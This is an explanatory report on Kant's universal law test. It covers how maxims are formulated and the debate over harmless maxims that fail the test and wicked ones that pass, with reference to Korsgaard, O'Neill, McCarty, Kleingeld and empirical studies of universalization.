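# False Positives, False Negatives and the Description of Maxims in Kant's Universal Law Test

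## How the universal law test works

The universal law test is a procedure for judging whether a person may act as they plan to. The person takes the principle behind the plan, imagines everyone acting on it, and checks whether they can still will the plan in that world. Immanuel Kant introduced the test in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) as a way of stating the supreme principle of morality. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, often over critics' examples of harmless principles that fail the test and wicked ones that pass it. Many of these results depend on how the principle is worded.

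### The formula and the parts of a maxim

Kant's supreme principle is the categorical imperative, a command that binds all rational beings whatever they want. He formulated it in several ways. The test comes from the formulation at 4:421 (volume and page of the standard German edition, which scholars use for all translations), which requires you to act only on a maxim "through which you can at the same time will that it become a universal ...". Kant soon restates this with a universal law of *nature*, and he uses that version in his examples, where one imagines people acting on the maxim as regularly as stones fall.

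A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. Kant calls it subjective and contrasts it with the practical law, the principle on which every rational being ought to act. An agent's maxim may reflect ignorance or mere inclination, so having one is not in itself praiseworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the usual form as "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve E", where C is a type of situation, A is a type of act and E is an end.

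Kant does not always state all three parts of a maxim. His statement of the false-promise maxim mentions no end, so the reader has to supply it from the story. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Christine Korsgaard (1985) argues that a maxim must always include the end, because the test examines whether an agent's reason for acting is sufficient, and a maxim without an end contains no recognisable reason.

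It is unclear whether a maxim should describe the circumstances as they are or as the agent believes them to be. Kant's borrower acts when he *believes* himself to be in distress. Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, prefers the objective form, "when you are in circumstances C". The choice makes little difference for the borrower, but for an agent who has misread the situation the two forms are different principles, and one may pass the test while the other fails.

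### The procedure

The Stanford entry follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in laying the test out as a sequence:

1. State the maxim of the proposed action.
2. Turn it into a law of nature, so that everyone in C does A in order to achieve E.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law.
4. If it is, ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

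An action is permissible only if its maxim passes every step of the test. A maxim involves a contradiction in conception if no one can coherently think of it as a law for everyone. It involves a contradiction in the will if people can think of it as such a law but cannot rationally will it to be one.

Interpreters disagree about what "contradiction" means in Kant's test. This report uses Korsgaard's practical contradiction reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. On rival readings, the contradiction is a logical impossibility in the imagined world or a clash with natural purposes. Korsgaard grants that Kant's texts contain language supporting all three readings.

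Her main argument for the practical reading comes from Kant's account of means and ends. Willing an end, unlike wishing for it, means thinking of oneself as the cause that will bring it about. A rational agent who wills an end therefore also wills the indispensable means within his power. If he also wills that those means should stop working, his will contains a practical contradiction. This notion of rational willing has no moral content, which is an advantage. If "rational" already meant "opposed to bad outcomes for everyone", Kant would be assuming the link between reason and morality that he set out to prove.

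### A false promise

A man needs money. He knows that he will be unable to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it by a fixed date. May he make the promise?

With the slots filled, his maxim is: when I am short of money, I will borrow on a promise that I know I will not keep, in order to get the money. The corresponding law of nature is that everyone short of money borrows on such promises. The Stanford entry adds that, since this is a law of nature, we may assume that people know about it. Kant thinks it is obvious that nobody would believe the promise and that people would laugh at it as "vain pretense".

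The man intends to get money by promising, but he must also will a world in which promising gets no money. His purpose would therefore fail under his own law. This is enough for a contradiction in conception, whether or not he would like living in such a world.

On Korsgaard's account, the test picks out actions that work only because they are exceptions to what others do. A false promise, for example, is effective because other people are honest. Kant describes wrongdoing similarly. When we transgress a duty, he says, we do not will our maxim as a law for all, but want its opposite to remain the law while we make an exception for ourselves.

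The maxim fails because, in a world where everyone acted on it, a false promise would no longer get the man his loan. The unpleasantness of that world does not count against the maxim at this stage. John Stuart Mill missed this when he complained that Kant never finds a contradiction in immoral rules, and shows only that their universal adoption would have consequences no one would choose. The test also does not predict the effects of the man's own lie. Nobody supposes that one lie will bring down lending, and Kant separates the question of duty from the question of prudence before he begins. A false promise might benefit the man or damage his credit later, but neither possibility decides whether he may make it.

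Philosophers commonly treat this as Kant's best example. Neven Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can’t Get No . . . Contradiction*, thinks that even here the argument breaks down. He reconstructs it as a chain. Everyone adopts the maxim; so there is no good reason to trust promises; so everyone believes that there is none; so nobody trusts promises; so promising collapses. He then disputes every inference in it:

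- People who lie when it suits them will often find that keeping their word suits them better. If one promise in five were false and lenders could not tell which, a lender who trusted a promise would still be right four times in five.
- Even if promises were worthless, not everyone would know it. Children take time to learn such things, and some adults never do.
- Even if everyone did know it, a clever enough liar might persuade someone that this promise was the exception.
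- A lender who trusts nobody may lend all the same, counting on a court or on threats to recover the money.

The example of the lender who relies on enforcement does little to show that Kant's borrower could still get a loan. Such a lender can profit from people who are *unwilling* to pay, but Kant's borrower is unable to, and a court cannot extract money he does not have. The credulous lender is a harder problem for Kant, whose claim that no one would believe the promise is surely too strong. The practical reading needs only a weaker claim, since a means that works on just a few credulous people is not much of a means. But its defenders must then say how unreliable the means has to become before the maxim fails.

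The one-in-five case is the most instructive because it depends on wording. Sesardić adds a clause to Kant's maxim, "when it is in my interest to do so", and with that clause a good deal of honest repayment remains in the imagined world. Korsgaard has us imagine false promising as the *standard procedure* for getting ready cash, which leaves hardly any honest borrowers. Kant's own sentence falls between the two, because it covers everyone who believes himself in distress but not people who borrow when they are comfortably off. So even the easiest case in the literature yields three different worlds, depending on how one fills the maxim's slots.

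### Never helping others

Kant's other example about how we treat other people gives a different result. A man whose life is going well sees others struggling with hardships that he could relieve. He takes nothing from them and does not envy them, but he does not care to contribute to their welfare. His maxim might run: when others are in need and I could help, I will not, in order to keep my time and money for my own pursuits.

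If everyone acted on this maxim, Kant says, the human race could get along perfectly well, and even better than in a world where people chatter about benevolence and cheat whenever they can. The man would also achieve his purpose, because he would keep his time and money in a world where nobody helps anybody. So there is no contradiction in conception.

He runs into trouble when he tries to will that world, because he could come to need the love and sympathy of others, and his own law would leave him no hope of receiving them. On Korsgaard's reading, the law thwarts a purpose that belongs to having a will at all, rather than the purpose written in the maxim. She suggests two candidates, the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends and its freedom to take up new ones. People often cannot achieve their ends alone, so a world without mutual aid would undercut both.

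A tough-minded man may answer that he would rather take his chances. Korsgaard starts from the premise that everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty, so what someone can will cannot be a matter of personal taste. This rules out one version of his reply. But a Kantian must still show that every rational will contains the purposes in question, and Korsgaard calls her own account of them a sketch. Contradictions in the will are therefore harder to establish than the contradiction in the false promise, which needed no such premise because the man had supplied the purpose himself.

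Kant links contradictions in conception to strict duty and contradictions in the will to wide duty, which is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Thomas Hill, distinguishes the two by their form. A strict duty requires that one never (or always) do a certain thing in certain circumstances, while a wide duty requires only that one do it sometimes and to some extent. The man must not make it his policy never to help, but it does not follow that he must help the next person he meets.

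### When the verdict is wrong

A test that sorts maxims into two groups can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is a permissible maxim that fails the test. A false positive is an impermissible maxim that passes it. ("Positive" here means a pass, whereas in medicine a positive result is usually the bad news.)

| | Maxim is permissible | Maxim is impermissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | Correct | False positive |
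| **Fails the test** | False negative | Correct |

McCarty, in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015), gives this example of a purported false negative: "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". If every depositor did this, the banks could not pay, yet there is nothing wrong with emptying one's account on a particular day. Killing out of hatred is an example of a false positive. The killer wants his victim dead, and he could still achieve this if everyone killed out of hatred. Korsgaard concedes that a practical contradiction is difficult to find in such a case.

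Anyone who offers a case like these is claiming that the test gives a particular verdict on the maxim and that this verdict is mistaken. The second claim must come from ordinary moral judgement rather than the test, so the counterexample works only if our judgement of the case is more secure than the test. Someone with complete confidence in the test could reject that judgement and conclude that withdrawing one's savings on April 15th is wrong after all.

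Kant cannot easily dismiss common moral judgments that conflict with the test. He says that common human reason has the principle "always before its eyes" and judges by it, and that ordinary people can hope to get moral questions right as well as any philosopher. He even thinks their judgment almost more secure, because irrelevant considerations easily distract philosophers. In the opening part of the Groundwork, he works from common moral thinking back to the principle it uses. If the principle condemns something that common moral thinking firmly allows, the natural conclusion is that Kant has misstated the principle or that someone has misapplied it.

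Kant does not trust ordinary judgement completely, though. At 4:405 he describes a propensity to argue against the strict laws of duty and bend them to suit our wishes. This is a reason to be suspicious when a person's sense that an act is harmless happens to serve that person's interests. It is little reason to doubt our judgement about the savings case, or our judgement that killing from hatred is wrong. Kant also warns in the preface that a principle's apparent adequacy is not wholly secure proof that it is correct. That warning is about cases that fit the principle, so it does not justify dismissing cases that conflict with it.

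### Where an error can enter

When a verdict does look wrong, the fault may lie at any of four points in the procedure.

The universal law test applies to a maxim that someone has already put into words, and many true descriptions fit any one act. Kant's borrower, for example, is making a promise he will not keep, getting himself out of distress, and dealing with a particular lender on a particular day. If he may choose which description to test, he may be able to determine whether his maxim passes.

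The next step turns the maxim into a law for everyone in C, so the narrower C is, the fewer people the law covers. The test's result also depends on what people in the imagined world know, as the dispute over credulous lenders showed.

The search for a contradiction can go wrong even when the maxim is stated honestly and the imagined world is clear. Interpreters disagree about what counts as a contradiction, and those who use the practical reading still have to decide how badly a plan must fail to count as one, and which purposes every rational will contains.

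The last step is from the maxim back to the act. The formula tests principles, but a person usually wants to know whether they may do a particular thing, and people can do the same thing on different principles. The man who resolves never to help anyone has a maxim that fails. Suppose he walks past a collection box on that maxim, and the woman behind him walks past it because she has already given her money elsewhere. They have done the same thing, but his maxim is impermissible and hers presumably is not.

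## Harmless maxims that fail

The best-known false negatives concern tennis, bank accounts and toy trains. Hardly anyone thinks the people in these examples do wrong, so defenders of the test usually reply that the critic has worded the maxim badly. The strength of that reply depends on why the maxim fails, which varies from case to case.

### Tennis, savings and toy trains

A man wants to play tennis without a crowd. His neighbours spend Sunday mornings in church and he does not, so he plays then. His maxim seems to be "In order to avoid crowded courts, I will play on Sunday mornings." If everyone acted on this maxim, the courts would be crowded on Sunday mornings, so the maxim seems to fail Kant's test even though it is harmless. Chris Perkins (2008), in *Formulating Maxims*, an essay in an undergraduate philosophy journal, takes the case from the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who used it in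 *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), though others may have used it earlier. Wood thinks such results show that Kant's formula is an incomplete or defective statement of the basic principle of morality.

McCarty's example of withdrawing all one's savings on 15 April may be older too, since he treats such cases as already familiar. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 million dollars and keeps 10 million on hand. If they all try to withdraw their savings on 15 April, the bank can pay only a tenth of what it owes.

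Both plans fail because too many people do the same thing at the same time. The tennis player picks Sunday because other people stay away then, but the saver picks 15 April for a reason that has nothing to do with other depositors, perhaps because he has to pay for a house on the 16th. If his maxim is to withdraw his savings when he needs them for a house, everyone can act on it, because people buy houses on different days and banks already cope with that. The contradiction came from including the date, which was incidental to his reason for going to the bank.

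In *Acting on Principle* (1975), published under the name Onora Nell, Onora O'Neill describes a collector whose maxim is to buy clockwork trains but never to sell them. If nobody ever sells a train, nobody can buy one, however long they wait. The collector needs a seller, but a law that gives everyone his role leaves none. O'Neill calls maxims like this "non-reciprocal".

Afroogh, in *Non-Inclusiveness of Kantian Ethics*, adds maxims with a goal that only one person can reach, such as becoming the most morally exceptional person in one's community. Afroogh concludes that nobody can will such a maxim as a law, because not everyone can succeed. This confuses everyone trying with everyone succeeding. A runner who wants to win can also will that all the others run to win. Kant asks us to imagine a world in which everyone *acts* on the maxim, and somebody may still come out best.

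### Four courts and two hundred members

In the tennis case, suppose a club has 200 members and four courts, everyone plays singles, and a game lasts an hour. At ten o'clock on Sunday there is room for eight players. Normally two pairs turn up, two courts stay empty, and the man gets the quiet game he wanted.

If every member acts on the man's maxim, 200 people arrive for eight places and 192 of them have no court. If they draw lots, he has a 4% chance of a game. His purpose would fail with far fewer people, since eight players fill the courts. On the practical reading, this is the same kind of contradiction as the borrower's, since both plans work only because other people do something else.

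The two men differ in a way that the calculation does not show. The borrower makes an exception for himself to a rule that he needs other people to keep. The tennis player does not need his neighbours to have a duty to stay away. If they gave up church for tennis, he would look for another quiet time and have no complaint against them.

Perkins uses this flexibility to reword the maxim so that the man will play when he knows the courts are least busy. If everyone did this, Perkins argues, play would even out over the week and nobody would have to put up with a crowd.

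Whether he is right depends on how much the club's members play. If the four courts are open twelve hours a day, they provide 336 court-hours a week. If each member plays for one hour a week, the club needs only 100 court-hours, and on average fewer than 1.2 courts are in use, so everyone can find a quiet time. But if each member wants four hours a week, the club needs 400 court-hours, and no choice of time will avoid the crowd. Demand reaches capacity at 3.36 hours per member. The reworded maxim therefore passes in a club whose members play little and fails in one whose members want to play a lot, although looking for a quiet hour is equally innocent in both.

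The maxim works better with a conditional clause, as in "I will play when I find a court free." In the keen club, courts will be free less often, but the man can play whenever he finds one. The maxim cannot fail through overcrowding because it applies only when a court is free.

Perkins's general rule for rewording maxims is to leave out names, dates, times and places, and to replace any that mattered to the agent's purpose with the condition that made them matter. He argues that a rational agent chooses such details for a reason, and that the maxim can always state that reason instead. "Play on Sunday mornings" is bad advice once Sundays get busy, so it is not a general principle. He also points out that Kant's own maxim for the borrower contains no names or dates.

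This rule resolves the cases of the tennis player and the saver. It also answers the problem with false results that Perkins considers most serious, which is that the test can forbid an act under one wording and permit the same act under another. He is not much troubled if the test's results conflict with popular opinion. The rule does not help with the trains, however, because the collector's maxim has no names, dates or places to leave out.

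### McCarty's defence

In *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, McCarty sorts the familiar examples into three groups and gives each group its own remedy. Some remedies correct how the critic formulated the maxim, and others correct how the critic tested it. One way to reformulate a maxim is to add a conditional clause, such as "when I find a court free". McCarty claims that methods like this do not produce false positives elsewhere.

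He needs that claim because if an innocent agent may add a condition to make his maxim pass, a guilty one will want to do the same. Kant's borrower might adopt the maxim "I will make a false promise when the lender will believe me." Someone following that maxim, like someone following the tennis player's, would never act when the act would fail. A defender has to distinguish the two conditions without relying on the fact that we already know which man is doing wrong.

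One candidate requirement is that people must still be able to act on the maxim once it is a law. In a world where everyone plays when a court is free, courts do come free and people play on them. In a world where everyone makes false promises whenever a lender will believe them, lenders stop believing them (if Kant is right about lenders), so the condition is no longer met and nobody can act on the maxim. The requirement therefore permits the player's maxim and rules out the borrower's, but it also rules out the train collector's, which is harmless. He may offer to buy only from people who are willing to sell, but if everyone keeps every train, nobody is willing to sell. So a conditional clause of this kind cannot be the remedy for one-sided roles, and it makes sense that McCarty has more than one remedy.

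### Buying without selling

O'Neill's own answer was to test maxims in pairs. Two maxims are contraries if their universal versions cannot both be true, though both can be false. "Everyone buys trains but never sells them" and "everyone sells trains but never buys them" are contraries in this sense. O'Neill's rules for such a pair are:

- If one maxim can be a universal law and its contrary cannot, acting on the one is obligatory and acting on the contrary is forbidden.
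- If both can be universal laws, acting on either is merely permissible, meaning that it is neither obligatory nor forbidden.
- If neither can be a universal law, acting on either is also merely permissible.

The collector who only buys and the dealer who only sells both fail the test, so by the last rule both may carry on.

A maxim has more than one contrary, and *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* uses this to derive a contradiction from O'Neill's rules. It compares three maxims, each a contrary of the other two: never helping anyone, helping white supremacists to kill nonwhites, and helping nonwhites to escape them. Neither of the first two can be a universal law, so when we compare them with each other, the rules make acting on either merely permissible. The third can be a universal law, so when we compare the first two with it, the rules make the same acts forbidden.

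O'Neill's train example has the same difficulty. She rightly accepts that never buying clockwork trains can be a universal law. That maxim is also a contrary of buying trains and never selling them. If we compare the collector with someone who never buys trains, then, her rules make collecting forbidden and never buying trains a duty. Yet the same rules permit collecting when we compare the collector with a dealer, so the verdict depends on which contrary we choose. Testing a maxim against every contrary at once would avoid the inconsistency, but there are infinitely many of them.

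McCarty prefers to test the two halves of the collector's plan separately. Everyone can buy trains, as long as the law does not also stop people from selling. Everyone can refrain from selling the trains they own, if they want to keep them. Each half passes, so the whole plan is permissible.

The step from the halves to the whole relies on permission agglomeration, the principle that if you may do A and you may do B, then you may do both. This principle has exceptions: you may drink and you may drive, but you may not do both. McCarty allows for some such exceptions. If you bought trains on the condition that you resell them, keeping them would break a promise, even though buying trains is fine and keeping them normally is too.

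The false promise is a harder case. Suppose the borrower splits his plan into borrowing money on a promise and not paying out money he does not have. Everyone can do each of these. Combining them is wrong because someone who borrows while knowing that he cannot repay deceives the lender. A defender can say that the collector's halves are independent in a way that the borrower's are not, because the collector deceives nobody by buying a train that he means to keep. That is true, but it uses our knowledge that deception is wrong to decide how to apply a test that was supposed to establish that it is wrong.

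A more modest repair is to include in the maxim the collector's reason for buying and keeping trains, which is that he enjoys having them. The law then covers people who want trains for their own enjoyment, but not manufacturers and shopkeepers who make and stock them for profit, so the collector can buy as many as he likes. This changes how many people "everyone" covers, and there is some experimental evidence that ordinary people make a similar change when they ask what would happen if everyone did something.

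### What people mean by "what if everyone did that?"

It would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but nobody concludes that dentistry is wrong. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use this example in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) to explain their hypothesis that people imagine everyone *feeling free* to perform an act, rather than everyone performing it. Most people who feel free to become dentists don't want to.

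All the standard false negatives look harmless on this version of the question. Members are already free to play on Sunday mornings, and most still go to church. Depositors are free to empty their accounts on 15 April, and collectors are free never to sell.

To find out whether people reason like this, Levine and colleagues used what they call threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it and harmful if many do. In their main story, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a new hook that catches many more fish comes on the market. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook.

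In one version of the story, none of the other nineteen is interested in the hook. In another, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because of the danger to the fish. In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he will do no damage. The only difference is how many people *would* use it if they felt free to. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and excluded 394 who failed comprehension questions about the story. Of the rest, 76% thought that John could use the hook when nobody else was interested, and only 44% thought so when everyone was.

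A further experiment, with 250 people after exclusions, tested whether participants were just copying the neighbours' disapproval. In every version of the story, all the neighbours were interested in the hook but refused to use it out of commitment to traditional fishing. When the story said that the fish would collapse beyond a certain number of hooks, 51% of participants accepted John's act, compared with 93% when it said that no number of hooks would harm the fish.

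Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula. Let U(n) be the total welfare when n people perform the act, and let nᵢ be the number who would perform it if they felt free to. The probability that a person judges the act acceptable is then

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

where τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when there is little difference. If the fish would survive everyone's freedom to use the hook, U(nᵢ) is at least as high as U(0) and the act tends to be acceptable. If they would not, U(nᵢ) drops and so does the probability.

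This formula differs from Kant's test, as one of the experiments shows. On the practical reading of the test, the result depends on whether John's own purpose would fail if everyone acted as he does. In the lake story it would, because there would be no fish left for him to catch, but everyone else would suffer too, so the story cannot show which of these facts people respond to. The researchers therefore made John a tour boat operator who wants to use a new motor oil that increases his profits. If the fishermen all used it too, the fish would die but his boat trips would do as well as ever, so his purpose survives universalization. People still took the fishermen into account, with 71% accepting his use of the oil when the fishermen had no interest in it and 42% when they did. In a separate group, only about 10% thought that John would be less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used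 the oil, which confirmed that the story worked as intended.

So the people who changed their minds seem to have asked whether things would go worse for everyone concerned. Korsgaard is careful to keep a similar view out of Kant's argument. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, places this reasoning among contractualist methods, which look for rules everybody could agree to.

Most people did not reason this way either. In another experiment, each of 350 participants judged the hook story six times, with between 0 and 19 others interested. The fish began to suffer at four users in one version and at ten in another. Most participants ignored the numbers, with 55% accepting John's act every time and 18% rejecting it every time. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would be in danger. Levine and colleagues do not claim that universalizing is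 the main way people make moral judgements. When they asked a different group to explain why various acts were wrong, 77% of responses to threshold problems endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", against 20% for "that harmed someone". For ordinary harms such as hitting a person, 90% endorsed "that harmed someone".

Children showed a weaker form of the pattern. The researchers told 4- to 11-year-olds about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In one version, he is the only child who wants one. In the other, all the children want one but leave the stones alone so that the path will last. Almost four in five of the children who heard two such stories gave the same answer to both. Among the rest, 26 were stricter when everyone wanted a stone and 11 when only the boy did.

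These results can't establish that the universal law test is valid, because people might universalize and be wrong to, just as many people reason badly about probability. The results do bear on Kant's claim that ordinary people have his principle "always before" their eyes when they judge. If 27% of participants respond to the numbers, and do so out of concern for the general welfare, this gives little support to the claim on the practical reading, but it doesn't refute it either. Kant never said that people would apply his principle to every hypothetical case, and someone who imagined all twenty people using the hook, whether they wanted to or not, would have rejected John's act every time, as 18% did. Some of that 18% may instead have thought that even one hook would do harm.

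The hook is also a problem for McCarty's claim about conditional clauses. John could adopt the maxim of using the hook when fewer than two others are using it. If everyone acted on that maxim, at most two people would use the hook at any time and the fish would be safe. The maxim passes for the same reason as "play when a court is free", and John's conduct fits it. Yet when his neighbours wanted the hook and held back, 56% of participants would not accept his using it. They may have felt that he was taking advantage of other people's restraint. McCarty could answer that they were mistaken, or that this is not an *appropriate* clause. The second answer would require a standard of appropriateness that permits the tennis player to take a free court while his neighbours are in church.

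Replacing "everyone does it" with "everyone feels free to do it" has the drawback of making permissibility depend on what other people happen to want. In the club with four courts, the man may play at ten on Sunday if seven other members want to, but acts wrongly if eight want to. The revised test also permits far too many unusual wrongs. If only one person in the world wants to commit a particular cruelty, giving everyone permission to commit it will hardly change total welfare.

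Levine and colleagues also ask how people choose which rule to universalize, a question their experiments do not answer. Suppose that John uses the hook on 17 July. The rule could be that everybody may use the hook, that everybody may use it on 17 July, or that everybody named John may use it. The participants evidently settled on something like the first without being told to, and nobody yet knows how they did it.

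## Wicked maxims that pass under an honest description

Against the usual defences of Kant, Forschler argues in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"* that the test can push an agent to qualify a harmless maxim that fails, but gives him no reason to qualify a wicked one that passes. A man who kills from hatred may describe his plan truthfully and completely, and his maxim still seems to pass. In such cases the fault probably lies in the imagined world or in the search for a contradiction.

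### Promising and killing

Promising depends on a practice. John Rawls uses this word in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) for an activity that exists only because people generally accept and follow certain rules. Korsgaard calls acts that depend on a practice conventional and contrasts them with natural acts, such as killing, which need only the laws of nature.

A practice can survive some violations, but if everyone breaks its rules, it stops serving its standard purpose. People then find another way to get what they want and abandon the practice. So if everyone acts on a maxim of abusing a practice, the practice that the abuser relies on disappears. Killing is different, because a knife works just as well however many people kill, and for whatever reasons.

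Paul Dietrichson illustrated the difficulty in the 1960s with a mother who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Every mother could conceivably follow this rule. Korsgaard objects that a baby's weight is not recognisable as a reason for killing it, so the rule is not yet a proper maxim. But her own example, killing children who cry at night more than average in order to get enough sleep, is no easier to deal with.

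Dietrichson lets such maxims pass the first stage of the test and stops them at the second, as contradictions in the will. Korsgaard rejects this because Kant links the second stage to wide duties, and the duty not to kill a child is not wide. She also points out that the state may enforce the duty not to murder but not duties that depend on having the right ends, because no law can make a person hold an end. She therefore thinks murder has to fail at the first stage.

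In his 2011 commentary on the *Groundwork*, Henry Allison surveys three ways of dealing with natural acts and, according to course notes from Pomona College, finds none satisfactory. Much depends on what counts as a contradiction.

### One murder, three readings

In an example that Korsgaard gives and calls silly, you are second in line for a job and are thinking of killing the candidate ahead of you. Your maxim is "When someone stands between me and a job, I will kill that person in order to get the job."

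On the **logical reading**, a maxim fails if the act would be impossible in a world where everyone acted on the maxim. The false promise fails because we would have to imagine everyone in need making promises to repay in a world where such promises no longer exist. This reading suits Kant's language, since he says that immoral maxims destroy or annihilate themselves. It also answers Hegel's objection to another of Kant's examples, a man who keeps money that someone has deposited with him. Hegel argued that a world without deposits contains no contradiction unless we assume that there ought to be deposits. The reply is that the man intends to *use* the system of deposits in a world where his own law has abolished it.

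A plan to kill your rival passes the test on this reading. A world in which the second in line always kills the first would be grim, but we can easily imagine it.

On the **teleological reading**, a maxim fails if it could not be a law in a system of nature organised by purposes. In a simple version, this means the maxim turns an instinct or a type of act against its natural purpose. Kant argues this way about suicide in the *Groundwork*, saying that the feeling of self-love exists to further life, so there could not be a law of nature by which it destroys life. In H. J. Paton's more refined version, the test is whether a will that aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could will the maxim as a law of human nature.

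On the simple version, we can say little about your plan until somebody decides what ambition is for. On Paton's version the plan fails, because people who murder their rivals are not in harmony. This seems to help with natural acts, but Korsgaard objects that the agent may not share the purpose his maxim would frustrate. A suicidal man does not want his instinct for self-preservation to work well, and you may not care about harmony. Paton could reply that reason itself commits you to harmony, and Kant offers some support for this. Korsgaard agrees that pure reason aims at a harmony of purposes, but she thinks we can learn how to achieve it only from morality. If she is right, we cannot use harmony as a premise to find out what morality requires.

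On the practical reading, your maxim fails if killing would no longer get you the job once everyone acted on it. This result depends on the maxim naming the job as your purpose. If you only wanted your rival dead, killing would still achieve that if everyone did the same. Korsgaard gives two arguments that killing would not get you the job if everyone acted on this maxim.

One is about security. Once you have the job, you have something that other people want, and under your own law they will kill you for it. Korsgaard treats staying alive as part of the purpose of getting the job, because you have to be alive to have it, and in general to want something is to want to be secure in having it. If staying alive were a separate purpose, the test would depend on whatever else each agent happened to want, and it might give different results for different people. She takes the idea from Mill, who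 thought that nothing beyond the present moment would be worth much to us if anyone stronger could take it from us in the next.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the murderer wants to hold the job securely. Suppose an employer ranks five candidates. The second kills the first, the third kills the second, and so on, until the fifth gets the job. Under the universal law, the second, third and fourth fail, but the fifth gets what he wanted. With only two candidates, the second does too. To find a contradiction in the maxims of these successful killers, we have to add that they want to keep the job and that someone else will later want it. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, doubts that secure possession is always part of a murderer's purpose. A man who needs one month's wages may be content to hold the job for a month.

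Korsgaard's other argument is that killing your rival gets you the job only if the employer goes on appointing the next person on the list. If candidates regularly murdered one another, employers would notice that they were not getting the best people and change the procedure, perhaps by keeping the candidates' names secret. Likewise, colleges would stop using entrance examinations if everyone cheated. This argument works however long you want the job for, but it relies on a guess about what employers would do, and it applies only to violence that exploits some social arrangement.

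The practical reading rules out some unselfish killings. Raskolnikov, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, tries to justify murdering a pawnbroker by arguing that the world would be better off without her. Korsgaard, in *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime*, considers the maxim of killing harmful people to make everyone happier. If everyone acted on it, everyone would fear being judged harmful, and people would not be happier.

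### Willing the maxim and its law together

Kant's formula requires that you be able to will your maxim *at the same time* as a universal law. Most interpreters treat the words "at the same time" as unimportant, but Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, defends a reading that depends on them. On this reading, you must be able to will the maxim as your own principle and simultaneously as everyone's law. The maxim fails if willing both is a contradiction in the ordinary sense, meaning that you will something and also will its opposite.

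The borrower wills to get money by a false promise, but in willing his maxim as a law, he also wills that nobody get money that way. Kleingeld, replying to the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, insists that the contradiction arises in a person's reflection when he compares his maxim with its universal form before acting, not inside the imagined world.

On this reading, a maxim can also fail even if everyone could act on it. Suppose I resolve to put my own interests before everyone else's without limit. I can imagine a world where everyone does the same, but in that world others subordinate my interests to theirs. I cannot will both that my interests come first and that they come last. This contradiction comes from the content of the maxim alone, whereas Korsgaard's argument against the selfish man relied on purposes that supposedly belong to every will.

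The reading helps less with the case of your rival. You will that you have the job, and under your law someone else will kill you to get it. These conflict only if you want to keep the job, so we are back to the question about security. But we could also apply the reading to a broader maxim. Kleingeld suspects that people who kill for convenience are not specially committed to killing, and would as readily injure someone or ruin him financially if that were enough. Their real maxim may be to subordinate other people's interests to their own. If that is your maxim too, it fails. But then we have condemned you by replacing the maxim you stated, which was honest as far as it went, with a broader one.

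Critics have complained that the new contradiction is superfluous. To show that the borrower wills two opposite things, we first have to show that false promises would get no money in the imagined world, and on the practical reading that already completes the test. Kleingeld replies that this failure *produces* the contradiction but is not itself the contradiction. Her distinction matters for interpreting Kant's text, but it matters less for false positives, because a maxim passes on both readings if it would work as a universal law and nothing in it sets the agent above other people.

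### Killing for convenience

In "Murder and Mayhem" (1989), Barbara Herman examines the maxim of killing whenever that is necessary to get what one wants. She thinks it passes the first stage of the test, because a world in which everyone acted on it is conceivable, and Hobbes described one. She argues that it fails the second stage. If I will anything at all, I must will the conditions of my continued agency, and these include other people treating my existence as a limit on what they may do. I cannot also will a world in which they kill me whenever that is necessary to get what they want.

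This result creates a further difficulty. Not helping others also fails at the second stage, yet Kant allows us not to help on some occasions. Herman asked whether it follows that "though we must not have a policy of killing, we may sometimes kill", and saw no way to avoid this conclusion. Allison called the difficulty the main problem for Kant's formula and thought it was enough to undermine the formula.

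Kleingeld argues that it confuses two ways of not helping. She imagines a medical student, Immanuela, whose principle is to help others. Immanuela helps no one for a week because she is studying for her exams in a remote place, but she would help an injured hiker who came to the door. Her brother Vic, who is studying for the same exams, also helps no one that week, but his principle is never to help. He would ignore the hiker, or kill the hiker if the knocking annoyed him. Kant permits what Immanuela does because she is limiting one maxim of duty by another, but he never permits anyone to act on Vic's maxim.

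The *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) supports this. Kant gives a positive score to a person who fulfils a wide duty, zero to one who merely fails to adopt its maxim, and a negative score to one who makes it a principle not to comply. A wide duty allows latitude in how we act on a good maxim, but it does not permit us to act occasionally on a bad one. The wording of the universal law formula also supports this, since it requires us to act *only* on maxims that we can will as laws. So if the maxim of convenience killing fails at either stage, nobody may ever act on it.

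This is a convincing answer to the problem about latitude, and it removes one of Korsgaard's reasons for insisting that murder must fail at the first stage, though her argument about what the state may enforce remains. But Kleingeld only assumes, for the sake of argument, that convenience killing leads to a contradiction in the will. If a killer can consistently will the world Hobbes described, Kleingeld's argument gives him no reason to stop.

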